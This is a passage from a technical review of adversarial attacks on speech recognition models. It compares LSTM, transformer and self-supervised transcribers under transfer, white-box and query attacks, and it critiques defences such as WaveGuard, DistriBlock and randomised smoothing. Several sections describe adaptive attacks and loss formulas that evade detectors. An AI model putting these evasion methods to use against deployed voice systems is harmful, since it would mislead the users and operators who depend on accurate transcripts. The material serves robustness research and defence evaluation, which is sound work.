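| Four without self-supervised pretraining | 6–8% | 63–91% |

To check that pretraining was responsible, Olivier and colleagues trained Wav2Vec 2.0 from scratch on labelled speech alone. These models were less accurate, which could have affected the comparison, so the researchers also included a pretrained model that had learned to transcribe from only ten hours of labelled speech. Its word error rate was 11.1%, close to the 11.3% of the smaller model trained from scratch. Perturbations from two larger pretrained surrogates produced about 43% of the target characters on the pretrained model, but only 7% and 11% on the model trained from scratch. Two random sentences match by 15 to 20% on this measure, so the perturbations did not transfer to that model.

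The rate between two transformers trained from scratch was 19 to 23%, hardly better than random text. This is the second case, after wav2letter, of large models without recurrence resisting targeted transfer.

Olivier and colleagues propose that a perturbation transfers when both models rely on the same features of the audio. Speech contains more information than transcription requires, so two networks trained only to transcribe can learn to use different parts of it. A network that has to predict the audio itself must learn more of those features, so it will share more of them with other such networks. The researchers didn't measure this overlap directly.

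If the hypothesis is right, a modest target should also transfer more easily, because it depends on fewer shared features. Olivier and colleagues trained five small Conformers and tried only to make each transcript start with the word "But". On average, 18% of the examples transferred, compared with none for the whole phrases in the DeepSpeech test. This agrees with the ablation's results on sequence length. The hypothesis is also compatible with Chen and colleagues' point, because an audible imitation of a spoken phrase contains features that every good transcriber has learned.

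Shared features may also explain why untargeted attacks transfer better to some models than to others. Xie and colleagues' perturbations for Wav2Vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's word error rate from 2% to as much as 19%, but had little effect on Whisper, which was trained on transcribed speech.

### Rebuilding the speech from altered features

If perturbations transfer between models because the models share features, an attacker can alter those features directly. In *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, Jin, Su and colleagues (2025) steer ordinary perturbations towards the low-level features of a speech model and report better transfer to three modern transcription models.

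Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, add nothing to the waveform at all. Their attack computes

x_adv = V(E(x) + δ),

where E is a self-supervised network that turns the recording x into features, and V is a vocoder, a network that turns features back into sound. In this formula δ changes the features, by at most 10% of their overall size. Over 50 steps, the optimiser adjusts δ to make the correct transcript less probable on a small Whisper model. It also penalises jumpy features and excess high-frequency sound.

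The untargeted attack raised the word error rate to 53% on a large Whisper model, 40% on HuBERT and 42% on Wav2Vec 2.0, none of which it had used during optimisation. On average, these rates were 26.6 percentage points higher than those of the strongest earlier method that Liao and colleagues tested. Rebuilding the speech with the vocoder but without the attack's loss gave an error rate of only 6.6% on the surrogate, so the vocoder alone doesn't explain the high error rates.

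Ten volunteers judged 86% of the altered clips indistinguishable from the originals, and transcribed the altered speech with an error rate of 5.5%. A vocoder can change almost every sample in a recording without changing what people hear, so SNR would be a poor measure of this attack. Liao and colleagues therefore compared it with earlier methods by holding all of them to the same minimum scores for computed sound quality, rather than to a common limit on perturbation size.

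### Models fine-tuned from a public original

The DeepSpeech copies were trained from scratch, but many organisations now fine-tune a public model, continuing its training on their own data. The private model starts with the public one's weights. Abdullah and colleagues suspected in their survey that such a connection explained an early exception, in which songs altered to fool Kaldi also fooled the Chinese service iFlytek but not DeepSpeech.

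*TransferBreaker* tests four public models from the Whisper, Wav2Vec 2.0 and MMS families against private versions of each, fine-tuned on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Untargeted perturbations computed on the public models raised the private versions' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%, at an SNR of at least 27 dB, so keeping the fine-tuned weights secret gave very little protection.

The usual remedy is adversarial training, which adds perturbed recordings to the training data and computes new perturbations on the model as it changes. The paper's own defence exploits the fact that the attacker has only the public model. It computes about half of the training perturbations on that fixed model, and the rest from a mixture of the public and private models' gradients. The loss is

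L(f(x), y) + 4 L(f(x + δ), y) + 2.5 · (1/d) ‖h(x + δ) − h₀(x)‖²,

where L is the ordinary transcription loss and y the correct text. The last term compares d internal values of the private model, h, on the perturbed recording with those of the public model, h₀, on the clean one. It penalises perturbations that move the private model's internal representation away from that of clean speech.

| Fine-tuning method | WER on clean speech | WER under attack from the public model |
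|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial training | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

The 27.8% figure applies to an attacker who ignores the defence. An adaptive attacker can fine-tune a surrogate with the same method on other data and use it to compute the perturbation. In the Polish and Portuguese tests, this raised the error rates to between 37% and 49%. Training only on perturbations from the public model gave a weaker defence, with error rates of 49% to 63%, so the mixed gradients help.

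### Transfer to a recurrent target

Neither of these 2026 experiments included a recurrent transcriber. Olivier and colleagues tested one, CRDNN, which combines convolutional, recurrent and fully connected layers, as well as a transformer. Both models came from the open-source toolkit SpeechBrain and were trained on the same 960 hours of labelled speech, without self-supervised pretraining.

Attacks had similar success rates on the recurrent model and the transformer. Targeted success was 5.9% on the recurrent model and 6.5% on the transformer, and untargeted success was 86.4% and 90.6%. With only 85 recordings, these differences are too small to show much about the effect of recurrence. The gap between these two models and the self-supervised ones is far too large to be chance.

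Untargeted attacks are the greater worry for anyone running a recurrent transcriber. Perturbations computed on transformers, with a thousandth of the energy of the speech, raised CRDNN's word error rate from 2.9% to at least 86%. An attacker who only wants to ruin the transcript may therefore not need a recurrent surrogate.

Fine-tuning could also expose partly recurrent systems to targeted attacks. A company that adapts NVIDIA's Parakeet to its own recordings starts from public weights that an attacker can also download, including those of the LSTM that processes the text. This work has not yet tested how well perturbations remain effective after a transducer is fine-tuned this way.

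## LSTMs and transformers under the same attacks

An attacker who has the model's parameters doesn't need to transfer attacks from another model. In 2022, Olivier and Raj ran the same attacks with this access on LSTMs and transformers trained on the same 960 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks. The LSTMs were much harder to attack when the attacker wanted a particular sentence transcribed, but easier when any error would do.

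Olivier and Raj compared two attention encoder-decoders (LAS) from the SpeechBrain toolkit, one built from LSTMs and the other from transformer layers. Both had been trained with a CTC loss on the encoder as well as the usual loss on the decoder's output, so they could use each encoder alone as a CTC model. This gave them four models that shared two encoders. They also included three versions of Wav2Vec 2.0, the self-supervised transformer.

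### Three ways to search

Projected gradient descent (PGD) fixes the size of the perturbation in advance and looks for the most damage within that limit. A common form of the untargeted attack repeats the step

δ ← Π(δ + α · g/‖g‖₂),

where g is the gradient of the loss on the correct text and α is the length of the step. The projection Π leaves δ alone if it is within the limit and otherwise scales it down. If a recording has ‖x‖₂ = 100, an SNR limit of 30 dB allows ‖δ‖₂ up to 100/10^1.5, or 3.16. When a step takes δ to a length of 4, the projection multiplies every sample by 0.79. Olivier and Raj ran 100 steps at several SNR limits, then repeated the attack with a cap on each sample instead of a limit on energy.

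The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the quietest perturbation that produces a chosen text. Olivier and Raj's version resembles the first stage of the attack on DeepSpeech and ran for 5,000 steps. For each clip, they used whichever of three target sentences was closest in length to the real transcript.

The genetic attack, which needs no gradients, scores each candidate perturbation by the loss on the correct text. Its inventors tested it on a system with only ten labels. Making a full transcriber output a chosen sentence this way is far harder, so Olivier and Raj only tried to cause errors. They ran the attack for 2,000 iterations at an average SNR of 20 dB.

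### Hard to steer, easy to disrupt

They ran the Carlini-Wagner and genetic attacks on 100 clips from LibriSpeech's clean test set:

| Model | WER on clean speech | Targeted success | Mean SNR of targeted attack | WER against the target | WER under genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, attention | 5.0% | 66% | 14 dB | 17.0% | 25.5% |
| LSTM, CTC | 6.2% | 91% | 23 dB | 4.6% | 24.3% |
| Transformer, attention | 4.1% | 100% | 37 dB | 0% | 21.6% |
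| Transformer, CTC | 5.9% | 100% | 40 dB | 0% | 20.6% |

The perturbations for the LSTM attention model had about 200 times as much energy as those for the transformer attention model, and still failed on a third of the clips. This gap is too large to be due to chance. The three Wav2Vec models behaved like the other transformers, with attacks succeeding 100% of the time at 32 to 35 dB.

PGD reversed the order, raising the LSTMs' error rates more than the transformers'. The genetic attack also did slightly more damage to the LSTMs. Perturbations that Olivier and Raj computed on Wav2Vec's pretrained encoder and applied unchanged to the other models harmed the LSTMs more as well. At 20 dB, these perturbations gave error rates of about 23% on both LSTMs, 8% on the transformer attention model and 13% on the transformer CTC model.

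The last two attacks don't use the victim's gradients, so a quirk of those gradients can't fully explain why the LSTMs did worse in untargeted tests. Perhaps LSTMs are easy to disrupt but hard to push toward a chosen transcript, because a disturbance that spreads through the recurrent state could cause many errors while making it difficult to set one word without disturbing the others. Olivier and Raj did not test this idea, and they call the reversal hard to explain.

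But the targeted results undermine the transformers' good results under PGD. Any perturbation that makes a model output the attacker's sentence is also an untargeted success, with a word error rate of around 100% against what the speaker said. The Carlini-Wagner attack always found such a perturbation for the transformers at 30 dB or quieter. If PGD left a transformer well below 100% at a 30 dB limit, then PGD's 100 steps missed perturbations that exist. The LSTM attention model can fail just as completely, since PGD perturbations computed on its own encoder with the CTC loss gave it an error rate of 121% at 25 dB. At that level, the PGD ranking probably reflects how quickly the search succeeds on each model more than how much damage is possible.

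### When a failed attack proves little

The LSTMs' resistance to targeted attacks raises the same doubt. A failed attack only shows that a particular search did not find a successful perturbation, and one may still exist. Gradient-based searches fail when the gradient gives them poor directions.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine published defences for image classifiers. Seven of them worked by making gradients hard to use, a fault called gradient obfuscation. Attacks designed around this fault broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Some of the defences contained steps without a useful derivative, and others added randomness. Gradient obfuscation can also arise when a computation feeds its output back into itself many times, as an LSTM does by design, because this can make gradients vanish or explode.

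Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing for this reason:

- A single-step attack works better than an iterative one.
- An attack without gradients works better than one with them.
- Success stays below 100% even when the perturbation can be as large as the attacker likes.
- Random sampling finds perturbations that the gradient-based attack misses.
- Raising the size limit does not raise the success rate.

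The targeted attack on the LSTMs comes close to showing the third sign. If δ can be any size, success is always possible, because δ can replace the original speech with a recording of the target sentence. The LSTM attention model gets only about 5% of words wrong on ordinary speech, so it should transcribe most of that recording correctly. If both recordings are equally loud, this perturbation has an SNR of about −3 dB. The quietest perturbation that works is therefore somewhere between −3 dB and silence, and 34 failures at moderate loudness are little evidence of where.

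The failures also look like unfinished searches. If 66% of the clips matched the target exactly and the overall error rate against the target was 17%, the failed clips must have had about half their words wrong, assuming targets of similar length. The same calculation for the LSTM CTC model gives about half. More steps or a better step size might well have got the remaining words right. Olivier and Raj used the same settings for every model, which is fair in one sense, but settings that suit a transformer may work poorly for an LSTM.

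Earlier attacks on other LSTMs support the same conclusion. The targeted attacks on DeepSpeech and the Lingvo model always succeeded, which makes it unlikely that LSTMs can fully resist such attacks. Neither experiment tested a transformer, so an LSTM may still need a louder perturbation than a transformer.

Olivier and Raj suspect gradient obfuscation in another of their results. The attention models resisted better than the CTC models, and they suggest this is only because a decoder makes the network deeper. The Carlini-Wagner attack's complete success on the transformer attention model fits that explanation, because the attack is good at getting around optimisation problems.

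Passing all five of Athalye and colleagues' checks would not rule out gradient obfuscation. They warned that the checks may miss some cases, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers have come to treat the list as a sufficient test.

### How much a weak PGD attack can miss

The attack by Xie and colleagues on live speech, which relies on predicting the next words, shows the size of this problem on a transformer. The victim model transcribes the first second or more of an utterance, and the language model Llama 3 8B continues the transcript by up to 15 tokens. A generator network then turns the text and the audio received so far into a three-second perturbation. The process takes about 0.66 seconds, nearly all of it for the language model.

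For comparison, Xie and colleagues ran 40 steps of PGD on the same three-second windows. PGD had the full recording, the correct transcript and exact gradients, so they treated it as a ceiling. The results for Wav2Vec 2.0 at 20 dB, after one second of speech and with no delay, were:

| Attack | WER |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1% |
| PGD with the whole recording | 17.0% |
| Generator with past audio only | 15.2% |
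| Generator with past audio and predicted text | 35.6% |

An attack that knew much less did twice the damage, so 17% can't be the worst case. Xie and colleagues credit the predicted text, and the generator did far worse without it. But when they gave the generator the model's own transcript of the upcoming speech instead of a guess, the error rate was only 23.5%. The results also vary unevenly with delay. A half-second delay cut the error rate from 35.6% to 16.3%, but a full second gave 18.9%. With one fixed random seed, some of these differences probably come from randomness in training. Still, if 40 steps of PGD can underestimate the possible damage this much on a well-studied transformer, 100 steps are weak evidence for ranking it against an LSTM.

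### Tests that would separate the explanations

Olivier and Raj used PGD for untargeted attacks and Carlini-Wagner for targeted ones, so either the goal or the algorithm could have caused the reversal. Running both algorithms with both goals would show which one did. If LSTMs also resist targeted PGD, they are probably hard to steer toward a chosen transcript. Otherwise, the Carlini-Wagner settings are the more likely cause.

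The attacker should also get more attempts at the LSTMs, such as 50,000 steps, several random starting points and a step size tuned for each model. If the required SNR keeps rising with the number of steps, the 14 dB figure reflects the limits of the search rather than the robustness of the LSTMs. If it levels off across many different searches, that would be better evidence of robustness, though still not proof. It would also help to start from a perturbation that already works, such as the replacement recording at −3 dB, and shrink it.

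For the LSTM attention model, an attacker could use the CTC loss on its encoder as well as the decoder's loss. The CTC version was easier to attack by 9 dB, and the gradients of the CTC loss bypass the decoder. Because saturated gates pass on almost no gradient, the attacker might also need another of Athalye and colleagues' techniques, which runs the network unchanged but computes the gradient as if part of it were a smoother function. They developed this technique for steps without a derivative, but note that it can give more useful gradients in any network.

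Comparing one LSTM encoder with one transformer encoder would not be enough to show whether recurrence helps or hurts robustness, because the two can also differ in size, depth and training recipe. Testing several of each, matched in size and trained from different seeds, would show whether the two designs differ more in robustness than copies of the same design do. A recording could count as robust only if it withstands every attack tried on it, which would avoid having to choose between attacks that give different results.

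### What the measures hide

By Olivier and Raj's rule of thumb, noise at an SNR of 30 to 40 dB is imperceptible, so inaudible noise is enough to fool the transformers, but fooling the LSTMs takes noise that people can hear. No listeners checked this. Olivier and Raj also tried Qin and colleagues' masking attack and found nearly the same success rates, with SNRs that differed by at most 3 dB. SNR doesn't account for masking, so a masked perturbation at 23 dB could be less noticeable than an unmasked one at 30 dB.

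The successful perturbations may have been much quieter than the mean SNR of 14 dB suggests if that average includes failed clips. The attack lowers its cap on the perturbation only after a success, so a failed clip keeps the loud starting limit. Olivier and Raj don't specify which clips the average covers.

Three target sentences is also a small sample. Carlini and Wagner gave each of their clips ten different targets, and Lu and colleagues found that changing the target phrase could reduce a universal attack's success rate from 96% to zero. Matching the target's length to the speech also removes a difficulty that a real attacker might face.

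LibriSpeech's clean recordings of people reading aloud may affect the ranking most of all. Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Robust Bench*, used the PGD code from Olivier and Raj's software package on many more models, including a recurrent DeepSpeech, and on recordings of TED talks as well as audiobooks. They report how many percentage points the attack adds to the word error rate, averaged over limits of 40, 30, 20 and 10 dB:

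| Model | Added WER, audiobooks | Added WER, TED talks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech (recurrent) | 62.9 | 51.5 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 base | 53.6 | 19.9 |
| HuBERT large | 50.0 | 13.9 |
| Whisper large | 43.6 | 63.6 |
| Whisper base | 96.7 | 80.3 |

DeepSpeech, the recurrent model, did worse than Whisper large by 19 points on audiobooks and better by 12 on TED talks. It was neither the weakest nor the strongest model on either set. Its closest match is Wav2Vec 2.0 base, which has a similar number of parameters and was trained on the same 960 hours of labelled speech. Wav2Vec 2.0 base resisted the attacks better on both sets, but it also had self-supervised pretraining, so recurrence is not the only difference between the two.

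Subtracting the clean error rate may make DeepSpeech look more robust than it is, because it already got 38% of the words in the TED talks wrong without an attack and so had fewer correct words to lose. Averaging over four noise levels also obscures how much noise it takes to cause errors. A model whose error rate stays the same at 40 and 30 dB but rises 100 points at 20 and 10 dB scores 50, the same as a model whose error rate rises 50 points at every level, although only the second fails at noise that people would struggle to hear.

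Part of a recurrent model's apparent weakness to untargeted attacks may be ordinary sensitivity to noise. In the same benchmark, white noise hurt SpeechBrain's recurrent CRDNN model about twice as much as it hurt two Conformers from the toolkit, by a score that adjusts for sound quality. But Wav2Vec 2.0 base did slightly worse than CRDNN, so transformers can have this problem too.

### Transducers

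Olivier and Raj did not test a transducer. Shah and colleagues tested two Parakeet models with 1.1 billion parameters each, a transducer and a CTC version. PGD raised the transducer's error rate by 69.1 points and the CTC version's by 71.2. If this transducer has the same kind of LSTM prediction network as later Parakeets, the LSTM made almost no difference. Shah and colleagues give no attack results for either model in their breakdown by dataset, so it is unclear which recordings these averages cover.

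The Parakeet result also casts doubt on Shah and colleagues' conclusion that CTC models resist attacks better than encoder-decoders, because the CTC Parakeet was among the most vulnerable models. Olivier and Raj compared pairs of models that shared an encoder and found that the encoder-decoders were more robust. Most of the CTC models in the benchmark belong to the Wav2Vec and HuBERT families, so their robustness may come from their pretraining.

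*Mitigating Closed-Model Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Modeling* (Yang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022), a study from Amazon, compared a fully recurrent transducer with a Conformer and a Wav2Vec 2.0 model. The transducer had five LSTM layers in its encoder and two in its prediction network. The attacker could only submit audio and see the output, up to 10,000 times per recording. One attack was evolutionary, much like the genetic attack. The other estimated the gradient by adding a small random perturbation to the audio and measuring the resulting change in loss. The SNR was 10 dB, so the noise had a tenth of the energy of the speech.

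| Attack aiming for "open the door" | LSTM transducer | Conformer | Wav2Vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary | 93.2% | 91.2% | 93.6% |
| Estimated gradient | 75.2% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

These success rates are within about two and a half points of each other, with the LSTM transducer in the middle both times, so architecture hardly mattered at this loudness.

The study's absolute figures are harder to believe. Its untargeted attacks raised the word error rate by only 23 points on average, yet a perturbation that makes a model transcribe an audiobook sentence as "open the door" should push the error rate on that sentence close to 100%. Either the untargeted search stopped far short of what was possible, or Yang and colleagues, who don't define success, counted targeted successes loosely.

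Their main aim was to detect such attacks. They added a Bayesian layer, which draws its weights at random from a learned distribution each time it runs. The layer's output varies differently from run to run for altered audio than for ordinary speech, and the system discards recordings that look abnormal. This cut the evolutionary attack's success rate to 9% on the LSTM transducer, 7% on the Conformer and 9% on Wav2Vec 2.0. The attacker also optimised against the detector, but only through queries. An attacker who had the parameters could average the gradient over many random draws, which is how Athalye and colleagues defeated several randomised defences.

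### Newer designs with a carried state

Xie and colleagues tested only transformers, so their study can't compare them with recurrent models. They argue that Whisper's design and training explain why none of four kinds of perturbation made for Wav2Vec 2.0 or HuBERT had much effect on it. This result shows resistance only to perturbations made for other models. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) used access to Whisper's parameters to make it transcribe chosen sentences at 35 to 45 dB.

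State-space models would make a more interesting comparison. Like an LSTM, they carry a compact state from step to step. *Spiking and Event-driven Neuromorphic Mamba Models for Efficient Speech Recognition* (2026) cites work in which state-space transcribers have lower error rates and fewer parameters than pure transformers. There seems to be no published white-box attack on a state-space transcriber.

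The nearest evidence comes from image classification. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024), the smaller state-space classifiers withstood a single-step attack better than comparable Swin transformers, but the larger ones did not. Under PGD, the accuracy of nearly all the models fell almost to zero.

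## Detectors and random noise as defences

The Bayesian layer that Amazon's researchers added to a transducer is one of many attempts to detect altered audio before anyone acts on the transcript. Other defences try to recover what the speaker said, usually by adding noise or by compressing and rebuilding the sound. Most of them rely on attackers' tendency to stop at the quietest perturbation that works, which a slight disturbance often breaks. An attacker who knows about the defence can prepare for that disturbance, which is called an adaptive attack. A defence's score is weak evidence of robustness if the defence hasn't been tested against such an attack.

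### Transcribing half the clip

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, a different group from the Amazon one, cut a clip in two and transcribe the first half alone. They compare the result with an equally long piece from the start of the full transcript. Two of their DeepSpeech examples show the difference:

| Clip | Full transcript | First half alone | Words that differ |
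|---|---|---|---|
| Original | then good bye said the rats and they went home | then good bye said the raps | 1 of 6 |
| Altered | this is an adversarial example | thes on adequate | 3 of 3 |

The disagreement is 17% for the original and 100% for the altered clip, so any threshold in between separates them. Cutting off the second half of ordinary speech mostly affects the word at the cut, but it can disrupt a perturbation more widely because the attacker optimised it on the whole clip. DeepSpeech's bidirectional layer also carries information backwards from the end of the clip, so the cut changes the network's state in the part that remains. Yang and colleagues did not test whether that layer is responsible for the disagreement.

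They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random altered clip gets a higher disagreement score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the detector reached 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech, while a small LSTM trained to tell altered clips from clean ones reached only 0.712 and 0.645.

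Yang and colleagues also tried to beat their own detector. Perturbing only the first half produced the target phrase in 2% of clips. Perturbing each half separately and joining them failed, because the joined clip no longer gave the target. Their best attempt minimised

‖δ‖² + c · [CTC(x + δ, t) + CTC((x + δ)_k, t_k)],

where (x + δ)_k is the first part of the clip and t_k the first part of the target. When attacker and detector both cut the clip in the middle, the AUC fell to 0.607. When the detector cut at a random point between 20% and 80%, it stayed at 0.889. An attacker who prepared for three cut points brought it down only to 0.785. They concluded that a random cut makes the detector robust.

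### An adaptive attack that worked

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined this detector and twelve defences for image classifiers. They got past all thirteen, although nearly all the inventors had tried adaptive attacks on their own defences.

They were suspicious here because Yang and colleagues' attacks often failed even with no limit on loudness, which suggested that the search was at fault.

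Their own attack included three partial clips, covering the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the audio, and required all of them to agree with the target at once. To choose t_k for each partial clip, they counted the characters in its current transcript and took that many from the start of the target. If half the clip gives nine characters and the target is "this is an adversarial example", the attack steers that half towards "this is a". Steering it towards the start of the network's current full transcript would conflict with steering the full clip towards the target, because that transcript is still wrong for most of the search.

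The attack produced the target phrase and fooled the detector every time, and it also worked at cut points between the three. The median peak of the perturbation rose from 41 to 46 on the 16-bit scale, an increase of 1 dB. An informed attacker therefore needed only a slightly louder perturbation to evade a detector that had an AUC of 0.93 against unaware attackers.

Yang and colleagues' best attempt had used nearly the same objective. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that it failed because of implementation details, such as the schedule for lowering the cap, but they could not check because the attack code was not public. So testing a defence only against attackers unaware of it overstates its strength, and testing it against a weak adaptive attack can too. The result also indicates that a perturbation for a bidirectional LSTM doesn't have to depend on the far end of the clip, even if an ordinary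 attack happens to produce one that does.

### WaveGuard: comparing a clip with a rebuilt copy

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, transcribe the clip and a transformed copy of it, and flag the clip if the two transcripts differ too much. Three of their transformations are simple: rounding each sample to 6 bits, lowering the sampling rate and raising it again, and filtering out very low and very high frequencies. Two others rebuild the sound from a compact description of speech:

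- Mel inversion reduces the audio to 80 mel bands, throws away the phase (the timing of each frequency's wave) and estimates a new waveform from what is left.
- Linear predictive coding (LPC) predicts each sample from the 20 before it, as x(n) = Σ a_k x(n−k) + e(n). It keeps the coefficients a_k, which roughly describe the shape of the vocal tract, and replaces the remainder e(n) with random noise.

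All five detectors worked against attackers who were unaware of them. The AUC was at least 0.99 for Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech and for Qin and colleagues' masked attack on Lingvo. Universal perturbations were harder to detect, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.97, probably because they garble the speaker's sentence instead of replacing it.

The adaptive attacker adds a second CTC loss, on the transformed copy, so that both transcripts become the target phrase. Hussain and colleagues wrote differentiable versions of the resampling, mel inversion and LPC steps so that the attacker would have good gradients. The results on DeepSpeech were:

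| Transformation | Starting cap on each sample | Mean relative level | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | −45.3 dB | – |
| Filtering | 500 | −44.1 dB | 0.45 |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 500 | −36.7 dB | 0.11 |
| Resampling | 500 | −32.7 dB | 0.31 |
| LPC | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.94 |
| Mel inversion | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.97 |
| LPC | 4,000 | −16.7 dB | 0.21 |
| Mel inversion | 4,000 | −15.1 dB | 0.48 |

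An AUC below 0.5 means the two transcripts agreed better for altered clips than for clean ones. Quiet perturbations defeated the simple transformations. Defeating mel inversion took a perturbation about 30 dB louder than is needed against an undefended network, which people would certainly hear.

That 30 dB is probably an overestimate. With the perturbation capped at 500, the attack on mel inversion produced the target phrase from the *untransformed* clip only 34% of the time, although a peak of 81 is enough to fool the undefended network. Since the cap was well above that, the search must have had trouble producing the phrase from both the untransformed and transformed clips at once. A better search might succeed with less noise.

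Hussain and colleagues think recurrence helps the defender. Each frame's output depends on other frames, so a perturbation has to remain effective after the transformation at every time step, whereas with an image classifier it only has to change one label. But both of the transcribers they tested were recurrent, so they had no non-recurrent model for comparison.

### DistriBlock: how sure the network is

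In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023) examine the network's probability distribution over all possible tokens at each output step. This distribution should be more spread out than usual when an attacker has made a token only barely the most probable.

With a vocabulary of five tokens, a confident step might have the probabilities 0.96, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and an uncertain one 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The median rises from 0.01 to 0.1, and the entropy, −Σ p log p, from 0.22 to 1.42. Pizarro and colleagues compute six such features, two of which compare neighbouring steps, and summarise each over the whole clip in four ways, giving 24 scores. Their simplest detector fits a normal distribution to one of these scores on clean speech and flags clips whose scores fall too far into the tails. The median averaged over all steps worked best overall, which surprised the researchers,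 and average entropy was about as good.

The tests included three attention models with LSTM decoders and partly recurrent encoders: one Italian, one English, and one English with a language model. The detector's AUCs against Carlini and Wagner's attack were 0.998, 0.999 and 0.951, respectively. For transformers and Wav2Vec models, the AUCs were between 0.989 and 1.000. Untargeted attacks were harder to detect, especially the genetic attack, where the detector did no better than guessing on the English LSTM without a language model.

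A detector with a high AUC can still be impractical. The researchers mostly set their thresholds to allow at most 1% false alarms. At that limit, a voice assistant that handles 10,000 ordinary commands a day would reject 100 of them, even on days with no attacks.

Pizarro and colleagues built the adaptive attack by starting from perturbations that already worked and adding a penalty on the distance between the clip's score and the average for clean speech. This lowered the detector's accuracy on the LSTMs to between 35.5% and 51.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. The perturbations also became much louder. On the English LSTM, the segmental SNR, which averages the SNR of short frames, dropped from 14.9 to 0.2 dB.

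DistriBlock proposes a fallback that exploits the loudness of the adaptive examples: filter the clip, transcribe it again, and compare the two transcripts. This detected them with 98% accuracy on both English LSTMs. But the attacker in this test knew about DistriBlock and not about the filter, so the 98% doesn't measure how well the fallback works against an attacker who knows about both. The fallback uses WaveGuard's method, and filtering was the easiest of WaveGuard's five transformations to defeat.

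### Adding noise and taking a vote

A detector can only reject a clip. Randomised smoothing tries to transcribe it correctly anyway. For a classifier f, the smoothed version returns the label

g(x) = the k that maximises P[f(x + ε) = k], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The system adds fresh Gaussian noise to the input many times and takes a majority vote over the outputs. If the noise is much larger than the perturbation δ, the noisy copies of x and x + δ have almost the same distribution, so the vote should be the same for both.

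In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj found that majority voting fails on whole sentences because 100 noisy copies of a clip typically gave 100 different transcripts. They instead used ROVER, an older tool for combining the output of several recognizers, which lines up the transcripts and votes on each word. For example, if three noisy copies give "turn of the light", "turn off a light" and "burn off the light", no sentence has a majority, but the word-by-word vote gives "turn off the light", which is different from all three.

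Random noise also makes transcription less accurate, though retraining and voting remove most of the loss. Deep Speech 2 had a word error rate of 9.7% on LibriSpeech's clean test set. Adding noise with σ = 0.01 raised it to 27%, and σ = 0.02 raised it to 63% (samples lie between −1 and 1). Olivier and Raj fine-tuned the network on noisy speech for one epoch, which lowered the rates to 11% and 16%. Voting over the transcripts of 16 noisy copies of each recording lowered them further, to 9% and 12%. Without retraining, a standard noise-reduction filter plus voting gave 14% and 26%.

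They then attacked 100 clips adaptively. Since the defence is random, the attacker averaged the gradient over 16 noisy copies at each step.

| Deep Speech 2 | WER on clean speech | SNR of targeted attack | WER under untargeted attack at 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 8% | 27 dB | 89% |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 16 dB | 71% |
| Noise in training only (σ = 0.02) | 13% | 15 dB | 63% |
| Noise in training and in use | 19% | 8 dB | 46% |
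| The same, with voting | 14% | 8 dB | 46% |

The targeted attack still mostly worked against the full defence, producing transcripts with a 6% error rate relative to the attacker's sentence, but it needed a perturbation 19 dB louder. Training on noise accounts for 12 of those 19 dB, even without adding noise during use. Voting recovers the accuracy lost on clean speech but does not itself add robustness.

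The paper's conclusion that the defence withstands every attack with inaudible noise is too strong. Noise becomes hard to hear at an SNR of roughly 20 to 25 dB, by the paper's estimate, and at 25 dB the untargeted attack still made the defended network get 60% of the words wrong. Olivier and Raj ran no targeted attack on their transformer, so the experiment can't show whether smoothing suits recurrent networks better than transformers.

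### How much the guarantee covers

For classifiers, randomised smoothing comes with a proof. Olivier and Raj carry part of it over to sentences by asking only whether a transcript stays close to a chosen sentence s. If a noisy copy of the clip has a word error rate below k against s with probability at least p > 0.5, then the same holds with probability above 0.5 for every perturbation with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

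R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(1 − p)) = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

So there is still a guarantee, but it is very small. With σ = 0.02 and p = 0.99, R = 0.047. A five-second clip has 80,000 samples, and if their root-mean-square value is 0.05, ‖x‖₂ is about 14. The guarantee therefore covers perturbations at an SNR of about 50 dB or quieter. Targeted attacks succeeded against the undefended network at 27 dB, which is too loud for the guarantee to cover. Raising p to 0.9999 only lowers the 50 dB threshold to about 46 dB.

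The statement also applies to a single noisy transcript, not to the result of the word-by-word vote. Estimating p with any confidence takes tens of thousands of transcriptions per sentence, which Olivier and Raj considered infeasible and did not attempt. Formal proofs for small LSTMs use a different method.

### A vocoder in front of the transcriber

Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, tried smoothing without a vote, and also a vocoder that rebuilds the waveform from its mel spectrogram. This is close to WaveGuard's mel inversion, with a neural network making the new waveform. They compared the recurrent Deep Speech 2 with a transformer under Qin and colleagues' masked attack. Each cell gives the error rate against the speaker's words, then against the attacker's sentence:

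| Defence | Deep Speech 2 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102% / 5% | 103% / 4% |
| Noise in training and in use | 97% / 87% | 99% / 26% |
| Vocoder | 48% / 102% | 37% / 100% |
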